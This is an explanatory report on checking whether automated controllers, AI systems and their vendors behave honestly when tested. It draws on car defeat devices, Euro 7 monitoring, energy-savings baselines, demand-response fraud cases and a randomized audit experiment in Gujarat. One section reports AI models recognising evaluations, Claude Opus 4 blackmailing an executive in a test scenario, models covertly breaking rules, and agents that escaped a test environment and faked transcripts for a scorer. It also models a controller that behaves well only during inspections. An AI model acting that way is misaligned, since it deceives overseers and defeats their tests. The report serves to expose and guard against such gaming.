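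In 73 of the 406 images with a potential defeat device, the logic was present but every pattern was switched off. In at least 268, the logic could affect the system that recirculates exhaust gas, and the settings confirmed that it did in 247 of those. The images came from car-tuning enthusiasts and a portal for repair shops, so 406 out of 926 is not the share of cars on the road that had the device.

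The inspection took less than two minutes per image on average and revealed a history that no exhaust test could have provided. Some software released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, contained an extra condition that made it recognise tests more precisely.

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control units, created both the Volkswagen and the Fiat defeat devices. They found no sign that the carmakers had written any of the code, but strong evidence that the carmakers had enabled the devices by changing settings. Anyone who inspects a building controller therefore needs that building's settings as well as the vendor's standard software.

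Software inspection has serious limits. The program looked for one kind of logic and wasn't designed to find Fiat's timer automatically. Contag and colleagues also depended on leaked technical documents to understand the software. A building owner would normally need the vendor's cooperation or a contract that gives an independent expert access.

Inspection is harder still when the controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted in training, because there may be no readable line of code that checks for a test. Experts can at least list the controller's inputs and remove any it doesn't need, such as a flag that marks commissioning mode. They can also feed it recorded data with one input changed and see whether its commands change. This altered test runs on a computer, so it can easily be repeated thousands of times.

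### Cars that monitor their own emissions

The newest remedy is to measure all the time, so that no test conditions stand out. The European Union's Euro 7 regulation requires new cars and vans to have an on-board system that monitors nitrogen oxides and particulates throughout the vehicle's life. This requirement has applied to new types of car and van since November 29, 2026 (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). From November 29, 2027, it will apply to nearly every new car and van sold, though small manufacturers are exempt from the monitoring.

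Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025), the system calculates the nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre after each trip and can update its status to normal, intermediate or error. It should report an error when emissions reach about 2.5 times the limit. The driver then gets warnings, and if nobody repairs the fault within 2,400 km, the car begins a countdown after which the engine won't start.

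Euro 7 also defines cheating more broadly than the older rules. A "manipulation device" is any design element that makes a car look compliant under test when it isn't compliant on the road, or that manipulates data on sensors, energy consumption, electric range or battery durability. A manufacturer that falsified only the telemetry would break the law even if the engine ran cleanly.

Manufacturers have separate duties to prevent tampering by others, such as a garage that disables a filter or winds back an odometer. They must minimise weaknesses in the engine controls, the battery, the odometer and the monitoring system itself, fix any that are found, and sign a declaration that the car meets the anti-tampering rules. The car also records possible tampering, and the record can be cleared only with a diagnostic tool.

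The scheme's weakness is that the vehicle again reports on itself. The manufacturer supplies the sensors and software and may model emissions instead of measuring them, although the car must record how much of a trip relied on modelled data. The readings go to the manufacturer's servers, and once a year the manufacturer passes them to the authorities with identifying details removed. US power plants also run their own smokestack monitors, but a test crew has to audit those regularly.

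Cars get much less checking. Before approval, the manufacturer demonstrates the system on a single trip in a fault-free car, and nobody checks its accuracy at that point. Later checks compare the car's figures with a laboratory or on-road test on ten vehicles, but the regulation sets no minimum frequency for them. The average shortfall over the ten is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\text{measured}_i - \text{reported}_i\right)$$

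The vehicles pass if $\Delta$ is zero or less, meaning that on average they don't understate their emissions. They also pass if $\Delta$ is below 30% of the legal limit and the typical size of the differences (their root mean square) is below 50%.

Euro 7 allows a petrol car to emit 60 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, so the reported figures must be less than 18 mg below the measured emissions on average. If ten petrol cars of the same model each emit 70 mg and report 55 mg, the shortfall is 15 mg and the monitoring system passes, although it reports illegal cars as legal. The road tests used to check the monitoring system would also show that those ten cars exceed the limit. But the authorities will use the reported figures to decide which other cars to test, and they would have no reason, based on those figures, to pick that model.

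A car's report also affects whether it can be tested. A car whose status is "error" isn't eligible for the usual emissions checks on cars in service, because the rules treat it as awaiting repair. This is reasonable for a car with a broken sensor, and the threat of a disabled engine discourages anyone from leaving the status at "error". Inspectors still need to track how many cars are excluded and why.

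Euro 7 has one good safeguard against altered data. The car computes a short code, called a hash, from each trip's figures, and the code changes if anyone changes the figures. An inspector can make a test trip, note the code and check that the same data reach the authorities. The regulation requires inspectors to check that the data are intact in this or some other way, but again sets no minimum frequency. The code also can't show that the figures were right when the car calculated them.

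The authorities also lacked a complete system for receiving the data. The European Commission acknowledged in its proposal that there was no EU-level provision for collecting, processing and storing the data, and asked for the power to create one. The manufacturers' first submission is due by the end of 2027.

Even so, continuous monitoring is an improvement on occasional testing. A system that has a few faults but does not falsify its reports will find broken filters that occasional tests would miss. It will also give inspectors a record to compare with roadside measurements, if they take enough of them.

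### AI models that recognise an evaluation

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the kind of ranking measure that Advani used, where guessing gives 0.5. A group of people scored 0.92. Both the model and the people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

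Recognising a test matters because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a reason to blackmail an executive. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to state whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since details that made a scenario look artificial could also have made blackmail less likely.

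Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They altered the models' written reasoning about being evaluated. The models covertly broke rules less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it didn't.

All these models are from 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. A more recent sign of the same problem came in 2026, when OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment faked entries in transcripts they expected a scorer to read.

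For someone testing an agent, the danger is that a low failure rate may apply only to the test. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests, and misreports its work 1% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The test will show

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

In ordinary use, where the system has no test to recognise, the rate would be 10%. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why making a test slightly more realistic helps only a little, since the measured rate gets close to the real one only when the system rarely recognises the test.

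An owner has an advantage over an AI laboratory because the building is real. A tester can put a known fault into an ordinary work order and see whether the agent reports it correctly. The tester uses the usual accounts and wording, because a title like "acceptance test 4" would reveal that the work order is a test.

### How a controller could learn the difference

Volkswagen's engineers had to decide to cheat, but a learning process can produce similar behaviour by itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects examples. In one, Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that sped up.

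The copying rate levelled off and then began to rise again. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs found only in the test environment. This required no understanding of the test, because programs that happened to slow down there survived and the others were deleted. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. Programs evolved that copied quickly only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed.

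A building controller that learns from a score could develop the same habit if its inputs differ between tests and ordinary hours and its score depends more on what happens during tests. Suppose the controller gains one point for each hour it saves energy by letting the rooms get too warm, and loses 20 points if an inspector finds a warm room. If the inspector always comes on Monday at 9 am and the controller knows the time, it scores best by cooling the rooms properly for the inspection and saving energy the rest of the week.

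With random inspections the controller has nothing to recognise, but it may still do better by letting the rooms get warm. If an inspection happens in any given hour with probability $q$, good behaviour scores better only when

$$20q > 1$$

The inspector would have to visit in more than 5% of hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. If that is too expensive, the deduction has to be larger, or the score has to use a thermometer that the controller can't influence and that records every hour.

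This argument shows that a controller could learn to treat tests differently, but not how often controllers do. A frozen controller can't learn an inspection schedule after installation, although it may have learned something similar in training. A controller that learns slowly from a single building may see too few inspections to notice a pattern.

A learned controller may also do better under test for a more ordinary reason. If engineers trained it mostly on mild weather and normal occupancy, and the acceptance test has the same conditions, it will do well because it has had the most practice in them. It will do worse in a heatwave even if it never recognised the test. An altered test or a year of readings from an independent meter reveals both problems, but the remedies differ. More training on hot days should help with inexperience. Training on inspection results could teach the controller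 to pass inspections, so the owner should keep some of those results out of its score.

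## Verifying claimed energy savings and grid services

Suppose a controller behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and an independent meter records every kilowatt-hour it uses. The owner still won't know how much energy it saved, because no meter can record a saving. Someone has to work it out from the baseline, the estimated use without the controller:

$$\text{saving} = \text{baseline} - \text{measured use}$$

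The same subtraction usually applies to demand response, in which a grid operator pays customers to cut their use when power is short.

Even when a site's meter is accurate, an error in the estimated baseline can give the site credit for savings it didn't deliver. Suppose a site's true baseline on a hot afternoon is 500 kW, and it cuts demand to 400 kW when the grid operator asks, a reduction of 100 kW. If the operator estimates the baseline at 550 kW, which is 10% too high, the site gets credit for 150 kW, 50% more than it delivered. A site that ignored the request would still get credit for 50 kW.

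An error in the baseline distorts a small saving more than a large one. If the true saving is a fraction $f$ of the baseline, and the baseline is too high by a fraction $e$, the reported saving is too high by a fraction $e/f$.

| True saving, as a share of the baseline | Reported saving if the baseline is 2% too high | Reported saving if the baseline is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times the true saving | 3 times |
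| 10% | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |

### Four ways to estimate a baseline

The commonest method is a before-and-after regression. An analyst takes a year of data from before the controller arrived and fits a line that predicts daily electricity use from the weather:

$$\hat{E} = a + b \times \max(0,\ T - T_0)$$

Here $T$ is the day's average outdoor temperature, $T_0$ is the temperature above which the building needs cooling, $a$ is the daily use that doesn't depend on the weather, and $b$ is the extra daily use per degree above $T_0$. Suppose the fit gives $a$ = 3,000 kWh, $b$ = 150 kWh and $T_0$ = 18 °C. On a 28 °C day after the installation, the baseline is 4,500 kWh. If the meter shows 4,200 kWh, the estimated saving is 300 kWh, or 6.7%.

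This method corrects only for the weather. If half the staff have started working from home on Fridays, the regression will attribute the resulting drop in energy use to the software.

A comparison group adjusts for changes that affect many buildings at once. If electricity use falls by 12% in buildings with the new controller and by 9% in similar buildings without it, the controller's share of the fall is about 3 percentage points. But the two groups may not be similar enough, because owners who buy efficiency software may also be more likely to replace old lamps and fix leaking dampers.

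An owner with only one building can switch the new controller on and off on alternate days and compare the two sets of days. The building then serves as its own comparison, with the same tenants and equipment. If daily use varies by about 10% for reasons unrelated to the controller, the standard error of the difference after $n$ days in each mode is

$$10\% \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A saving of 10% equals twice that error after 8 days in each mode. A saving of 5% takes 32 days in each mode, and a saving of 2% takes 200, or 400 days in total. Even after tests of these lengths, the measured saving would fall below twice the error about half the time for a controller that really saves that much. Correcting for the weather reduces the daily variation and shortens the test.

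On-off tests can mislead because walls and furniture store heat, so a controller that cools a building hard on Monday makes Tuesday's controller look good. Running each mode for several days at a time and discarding the first day reduces this effect. Testers should choose the next mode by coin toss, because otherwise someone could pick the mild days for the new controller. The "off" mode must also use the old controls with the settings they actually ran on, because a vendor who can change those settings can make the baseline worse.

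The strongest method is a randomized trial that assigns the controller at random across many buildings or homes. With enough participants, the two groups will differ very little in anything except the controller, including things nobody recorded. Such trials are expensive. They also estimate an average effect, so they can show that a product works but not how much it saved in a particular office.

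Grid operators often set the demand-response baseline for a single afternoon by averaging the customer's use on several recent, similar days, so the customer's behavior on those days affects the payment. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission alleged that a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, had inflated its baseline, and the mill settled the case in 2013. An optimizing controller scored on demand-response payments could gradually raise energy use on ordinary days without anyone intending it. Leaving those payments out of its score removes that incentive.

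### Error limits and measurement plans

ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, publishes Guideline 14 on measuring savings. It uses two measures of how well a baseline model fits. With $y_i$ for the measured use in period $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's prediction, $\bar{y}$ for the average measured use, $n$ for the number of periods and $p$ for the number of fitted coefficients, they are

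$$\text{NMBE} = \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)}{(n-p)\,\bar{y}} \qquad \text{CV(RMSE)} = \frac{1}{\bar{y}}\sqrt{\frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{n-p}}$$

The normalized mean bias error (NMBE) shows whether the model is too high or too low overall. CV(RMSE) is the typical size of an error as a share of average use. For a computer simulation of a building, Guideline 14 allows an NMBE of up to 5% and a CV(RMSE) of up to 15% on monthly data, or 10% and 30% on hourly data.

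A model that meets these limits can still be too inaccurate to verify savings, because a bias of 5% is as large as the entire saving from many software products. An ordinary regression also always has zero bias over the data used to fit it, however bad the model is. An owner should therefore ask the vendor to leave two or three months out of the fit, use the model to predict those months, and report the bias in the predictions.

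Guideline 14 also gives a formula for the uncertainty of the saving itself, as a share of the saving:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = \frac{1.26\; t\; \text{CV(RMSE)}}{F}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n'}\left(1+\frac{2}{n'}\right)\frac{1}{m}}$$

$F$ is the saving as a fraction of the baseline, $m$ is the number of periods after the installation, and $t$ sets the confidence level (about 1 for 68% and 2 for 95%). The 1.26 is an empirical constant. A hot day usually follows another hot day, so 365 daily readings contain less information than 365 independent ones, and $n'$ is the number of independent readings that would contain the same information.

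With a year of daily data in both the baseline and reporting periods, a CV(RMSE) of 10% and a correlation of 0.6 between the errors on neighboring days, the effective number of independent baseline days, $n'$, is about 91. A 10% saving then has an uncertainty of 13% of its value at 68% confidence, so the true saving probably lies between 8.7% and 11.3%. A 2% saving has an uncertainty of 67% of its value at the same confidence, which exceeds the guideline's already generous limit of 50%.

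The formula covers only random scatter around the line. It leaves out the staff who now work from home.

The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) is a framework for planning the measurement. It has four options:

| Option | What someone measures | How it would apply to an office chiller |
|---|---|---|
| A | The most important quantity at the equipment, with agreed estimates for the others | Meter the chiller's power and assume its running hours |
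| B | Every relevant quantity at the equipment | Meter the chiller's electricity all season, before and after |
| C | The whole building | Compare utility bills before and after |
| D | Enough data to calibrate a computer simulation | Simulate the old controls when no earlier data exist |

The chiller's disputed saving of 92 kWh a day is only 1.5% of the building's total use, so Option C would almost certainly miss it. Option B could detect it, because the saving is about a tenth of the chiller's own baseline.

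Under every option, the analyst has to make "non-routine adjustments" to the baseline for events such as a new tenant or an extra server room. These adjustments require judgment, and a vendor paid by results has more reason to look for changes that raise the baseline than for changes that lower it. A contract can require both sides to report such events as they happen and a third party to calculate the adjustments. To assess a vendor's claim to follow IPMVP, the owner needs to know which option the vendor used and who made the adjustments.

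### How AI cooling trials measured their savings

Early academic trials of optimizing controllers often used rough comparisons. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) lists several. One trial reported a 10% to 20% reduction in energy use for a heated ceiling, but the researchers approximated that use from the gap between the outdoor temperature and the water temperature setpoint. The setpoint is a command, so they didn't measure the energy used. In another trial, on cooling storage for a university campus, researchers metered the equipment, compared the readings with a regression baseline, and found a 20% improvement. According to the 2012 paper, this kind of comparison can statistically distinguish only large differences.

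The best-known claim came in July 2016, when Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in a data center by 40%. The software recommended settings to the operators. The announcement included a chart of one typical day, on which efficiency improved when the operators turned the recommendations on and worsened when they turned them off. This is an on-off test, but one chosen day doesn't show how uncertain the result is.

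Google also stated the result as a 15% reduction in overhead, which is the electricity used for everything except computing. At the time, overhead at Google's data centers averaged about 12% of the computing load. At a site with that average, the saving is roughly 1.6% of total electricity. All of these figures can be correct, so an owner needs to know what each percentage is measured against.

In 2018 Google and DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% from software directly controlling data-center cooling. They measured the savings against the site's historical performance, so any other improvement made in the meantime would also be attributed to the AI.

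The later trials in commercial buildings had a better design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learning controller at two sites, run with the equipment maker Trane. The researchers switched each site back and forth between the AI and the site's existing rule-based controls, and found savings of about 9% and 13%. The sites and equipment differed from Google's, so these lower figures don't prove that the 40% reported for its data centers was inflated. They are a better guide for the owner of an ordinary building, but two sites are still very few.

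More recent field evidence is thin. The largest figure in the review by Neubauer and colleagues is a 47.9% energy saving from a language model that chose temperature settings in a real office. The trial lasted about seven and a half weeks and had people in the loop. A saving that large is unlikely to come from daily variation alone, but it could easily depend on the baseline. If the comparison was with an office that cooled empty rooms all evening, a cheap timer might have achieved much of the saving. The figure also comes from two periods at one site and applies to one of the conditions tested, in which the language model worked without other aids.

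In a simulated hospital chiller plant described in the same review, a language-model controller saved 1.9% more than an expert's policy did. Some of the gap between 1.9% and 47.9% must come from the buildings and the methods, but much of it may come from what each controller was compared with, since an expert's policy leaves less to save.

Studies that find high savings are probably also more likely to be published. Neubauer and colleagues observe that a simulated saving of 3% with no field comparison isn't a clean publishable result. An owner who averages the published figures will therefore tend to expect too much. A sensible plan is to assume savings near the 9% and 13% from the on-off trials, then run an on-off test in the building before agreeing to pay for higher savings.

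### A randomized trial of smart thermostats

Engineering estimates of smart thermostat savings can be far from measured results. The US government's Energy Star program estimates that the thermostats save an average of about 8% on heating and cooling bills. To qualify a product, its manufacturer runs standard software on data from thermostats in customers' homes. The software compares how long the heating or cooling ran with how long it would have run if the household had kept its preferred temperature day and night.

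That baseline fits a household that never adjusted its old thermostat. Many people already turned the heating down at bedtime, so their real baseline was lower. The calculation counts the savings from that habit as savings from the new thermostat. It also relies on the thermostat's own telemetry rather than an independent meter.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in California that randomly assigned smart thermostats to households. The researchers tracked electricity and gas use for 18 months, using more than 16 million hourly electricity and daily gas readings. They found little evidence that the thermostats had a statistically or economically significant effect on energy use.

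Usage records suggest that the thermostats did not deliver the estimated savings because users overrode the energy-saving settings. The engineering estimates had not accounted for this behavior, so the thermostats could have worked exactly as designed and still saved nothing.

The trial used early models, and a newer thermostat that learns a household's habits may do better. The result also doesn't rule out savings in particular homes, such as one where the heating used to run all night. But it is a good reason to distrust forecasts for one home that are based on a national average, and to prefer a trial with a control group before a utility subsidizes thousands of devices.

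### Voltus: customers who had not agreed to cut

When money depends on energy savings, people sometimes claim savings that don't exist. People made such claims in the two US cases below. Neither case involves an AI system, but software that registers customers and calculates savings automatically will operate under the same market rules.

Both cases involve capacity markets, in which a grid operator pays in advance for a commitment to supply power or reduce demand in a future period. Voltus pools demand cuts from many customers and sells them to grid operators, including MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and the Gulf South. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) settled an investigation into what the company sold there between October 2016 and June 2020.

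In the auction for 2017–18, Voltus sold capacity from ten customers who had no contract with it and had neither known nor consented. They accounted for about 18 MW, or 8%, of the 226.9 MW it sold. Voltus had collected utility bills from potential customers while pitching its service. Staff used the account numbers on those bills to download meter details from a utility's website, which prompted users to confirm that they had permission. Voltus also registered some genuine customers for larger cuts than they had agreed to make.

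One company, registered for 0.8 MW, had asked for a dozen references and never signed. Voltus collected $438 in its name. Other companies had told Voltus they could not reduce their use at all.

According to testimony, Voltus planned to replace these customers with real ones later or report them as unavailable. If MISO had called on them and they had failed to perform, Voltus would have lost its payments and faced penalties. A contractor who handled the registrations thought the approach followed the written rules but went against their spirit, and he worried that an emergency would leave the company short. When he raised this with the chief executive, Gregg Dixon, Dixon questioned whether the contractor was suited to a start-up.

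Voltus agreed to repay about $7.1 million and pay a penalty of about $10.9 million. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. Both accepted the facts in the settlement but did not admit or deny the alleged violations.

The claims lasted for years partly because MISO paid for promises to cut demand in an emergency, and nobody had to calculate a reduction from measured use unless an emergency or a test occurred. A MISO employee had also told Voltus that it wouldn't have to show evidence of contracts when it registered customers. In October 2021, MISO began requiring companies like Voltus to upload the contracts' signature pages.

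### American Efficient: savings that would have happened anyway

American Efficient bought sales records from shops and manufacturers for efficient light bulbs, refrigerators and other products. It then calculated how much electricity those products should save and sold that amount as capacity to the grid operators MISO and PJM.

FERC gives the example of a refrigerator that Home Depot sold for $10,619. American Efficient paid Home Depot 15 cents for the record of the sale and claimed the right to sell the refrigerator's energy savings. It had no contract with the buyer, who didn't know about the claim. The company did the same for more than a billion items, and PJM paid it about $500 million over 11 years, or roughly 50 cents an item.

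The refrigerator may well use less electricity than a standard one. The dispute is about a second baseline, which is what would have happened without American Efficient. PJM's and MISO's rules require a project "designed to achieve" a reduction. FERC reads this as requiring additionality, meaning savings that wouldn't otherwise occur. By that standard, the saving is zero, because the customer would have bought the refrigerator anyway and the baseline already includes it.

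Some of the claims are hard to defend. In certain years, about a third of the capacity that American Efficient sold in one market came from products that shops had sold before they had any agreement with the company, so payments couldn't have encouraged those sales. According to testimony that FERC quotes, the company's policy director said the company didn't believe it was causing energy efficiency to occur.

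Inside Climate News' *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* reports that American Efficient didn't track whether buyers saved energy. Nobody metered the refrigerators, so there were no measurements to check the claimed savings against. The company still received a performance bonus for Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, which FERC's chairman, Swett (2026), puts at $26.9 million. Swett argues that the money should have gone to generators that did overperform. Savings calculated from sales records look as dependable in a storm as on a mild day, because they aren't based on measured use.

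On April 15, 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and five affiliated companies to pay $722 million in penalties and repay about $410 million plus interest, nearly all of it to PJM. FERC found that they had broken the market rules and committed fraud, partly by hiding from PJM that MISO and the New England grid operator had disqualified American Efficient.

American Efficient denies wrongdoing. According to *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine* (Camacho, 2026), the company argues that grid operators repeatedly approved its plans, that investigators used bad math and ignored evidence, and that FERC is punishing conduct the markets had long allowed. The company counts more than 30 approvals by PJM. These support its claim that PJM accepted the method, but they don't measure energy savings, and PJM may have decided differently had it known about the disqualifications.

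The courts haven't tested the fraud findings. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion for Alleged Capacity Market* (2026) explains that if a company doesn't pay within 60 days, FERC has to sue in federal district court, which considers the law and the facts afresh. The deadline passed in mid-June, and American Efficient filed for bankruptcy protection on July 18. Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order* found no FERC enforcement suit in the agency's public records as of July 22.

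The company's own lawsuit, in which it argued that FERC's procedure violates its right to a jury, was still pending. In November 2025, a judge had refused to halt the FERC case while that suit continued. On August 11, 2026, PJM asked the bankruptcy court to replace the company's management with a trustee. Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026) lists the hearing for August 26.

Even if FERC wins completely, it may recover little of the money. The bankruptcy petition lists assets of $1 million to $10 million against liabilities of about $1.4 billion. PJM has closed this part of its market. FERC approved the change in 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2026.

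### Stricter tests in MISO

MISO has responded to doubtful capacity by requiring more customers to prove that they can cut their demand. In a real-power test, the customer reduces its use and the meter records the result. Since 2019, companies selling demand cuts in MISO have had to run a real-power test or accept a heavier penalty if they fail to deliver the cuts in an emergency.

On November 17, 2025, FERC accepted a tighter version of these rules. According to the Troutman Energy Report, MISO made it harder to get a waiver from the test and set stricter requirements for customers who use a "firm service level" baseline. These customers promise to reduce their demand to a stated level rather than by a stated amount.

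A firm service level needs no estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used at that moment, but a customer can sometimes pass a test of it without reducing its load. For example, a factory that normally draws 10 MW might promise to go down to 2 MW. If the factory is closed on the day of the test and already draws 1.8 MW, it can meet its promise without switching anything off. The test is informative only if the factory is running normally at the start.

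A real-power test would have been hard to run on the customers Voltus had registered without their knowledge, since somebody would have had to ask them to shut down. The test is less useful against an inflated baseline, because a customer can make a genuine cut and still get credit for a larger one. Customers also lose some production during the test, which is why waivers exist.

### Access to meter data in PJM

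In PJM, the dispute is over access to meter readings. Companies that pool demand cuts from homes must submit hourly data from each home's smart meter within 60 days of an event, or PJM won't pay them. If a home has no smart meter, they may estimate its cut from a statistical sample of metered homes. PJM introduced sampling in 2015 because it was more accurate than the earlier method, which assigned every home a fixed saving based on historical data.

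The local utility owns the smart meters and their data. FERC's *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026) describes a complaint by Voltus, the company from the 2025 settlement, and Mission:data, which argued that independent companies often can't get the readings. They gave these examples:

- Voltus signed up nearly 20,000 homes in the territory of Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. The utility's online tool handles 10 accounts per request, so one round of readings would take about 2,000 requests.
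- Two utilities in the AEP group charge $50 per request and take two to four weeks. A home may earn less than $50 a year from demand response and needs several requests.
- PECO, in Pennsylvania, requires a two-step identity check that most of the customers' registrations failed.

A utility's own demand-response business can read the same meters directly. Voltus and Mission:data estimate that the obstacles block at least 4.9 GW of potential demand cuts from smart thermostats alone, though both companies would profit if the obstacles were removed.

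They asked FERC to allow sampling for any home whose data a company can't reasonably obtain, as long as the company swears to this and lists the steps it took. FERC had rejected a similar complaint from another company in 2024 for lack of evidence. On July 29, 2026, it granted this one in part and opened a written hearing on what the replacement rule should be.

To show that pooled data are accurate enough, Voltus submitted a paper on meter errors. If each home's meter has a random error of 2%, the error in the total for 100 homes is only about 0.2%:

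$$\frac{2\%}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.2\%$$

Meter error is the smallest part of the problem. If the baseline is 10% too high in every home, it is also 10% too high in the total, however many homes the company adds. Sampling adds another error because homes respond differently. Suppose homes cut their use by an average of 1 kW, with a standard deviation of 1 kW. A random sample of 100 homes then estimates the average to within about 20% at 95% confidence, and 400 homes are needed to get within 10%.

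The sample also has to be random. A company that chose the homes could favor those where the thermostat had worked well, so PJM or another outside party would need to draw the sample. Bulk access to the smart meters would avoid this problem. It would also preserve the main strength of the current rule, which is that the readings come from a meter that neither the thermostat nor the company claiming the saving can alter.

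## Choosing, paying and checking auditors

An outside auditor can draw a fair sample of smart meters, or compare a chiller's log with readings from a portable instrument, but its findings are trustworthy only if it has no stake in the result. Auditors often do have a stake, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't. A consultant hired by a controls vendor to confirm the vendor's energy savings is in this position, as were the Chinese testing firms that invented pollution data.

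### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order has required plants there with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

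The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules for auditors looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

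Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

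- **Assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** A back-check is a repeat measurement by a second party, made to test the first auditor's reading. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and without warning, typically about 10 days after the audit visit.
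- **Bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants in the old system, without telling the auditors there to expect them.

| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
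| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors also gave some very clean plants readings in that range, perhaps because writing down a routine figure was cheaper than measuring.

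The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

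The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

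The size of the effect depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The researchers also tested whether more frequent inspections would reduce pollution. Retired board staff raised government inspections from roughly two to four a year at a randomly chosen set of plants. In preliminary results reported to the study's funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the board cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly.

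### Which parts of the package mattered

Random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks began together at the same plants, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three measures depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the readings.

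Just as the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't randomize the bonus, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution was already changing.

The audits in the experiment could also miss pollution. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. Plants also knew the dates of ordinary audit visits in advance and could run their filters harder that day. The back-checks were unannounced, and product tests should be too.

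Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300. Most of that benefit is the value of cleaner air and water, so the figures are little help in judging whether a building owner would save money by copying the scheme.

### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after waiting three years for court approval. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can pick them. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that helped fund the experiment, found that the board still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. Instead, its officials read through the audit reports. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but made no changes.

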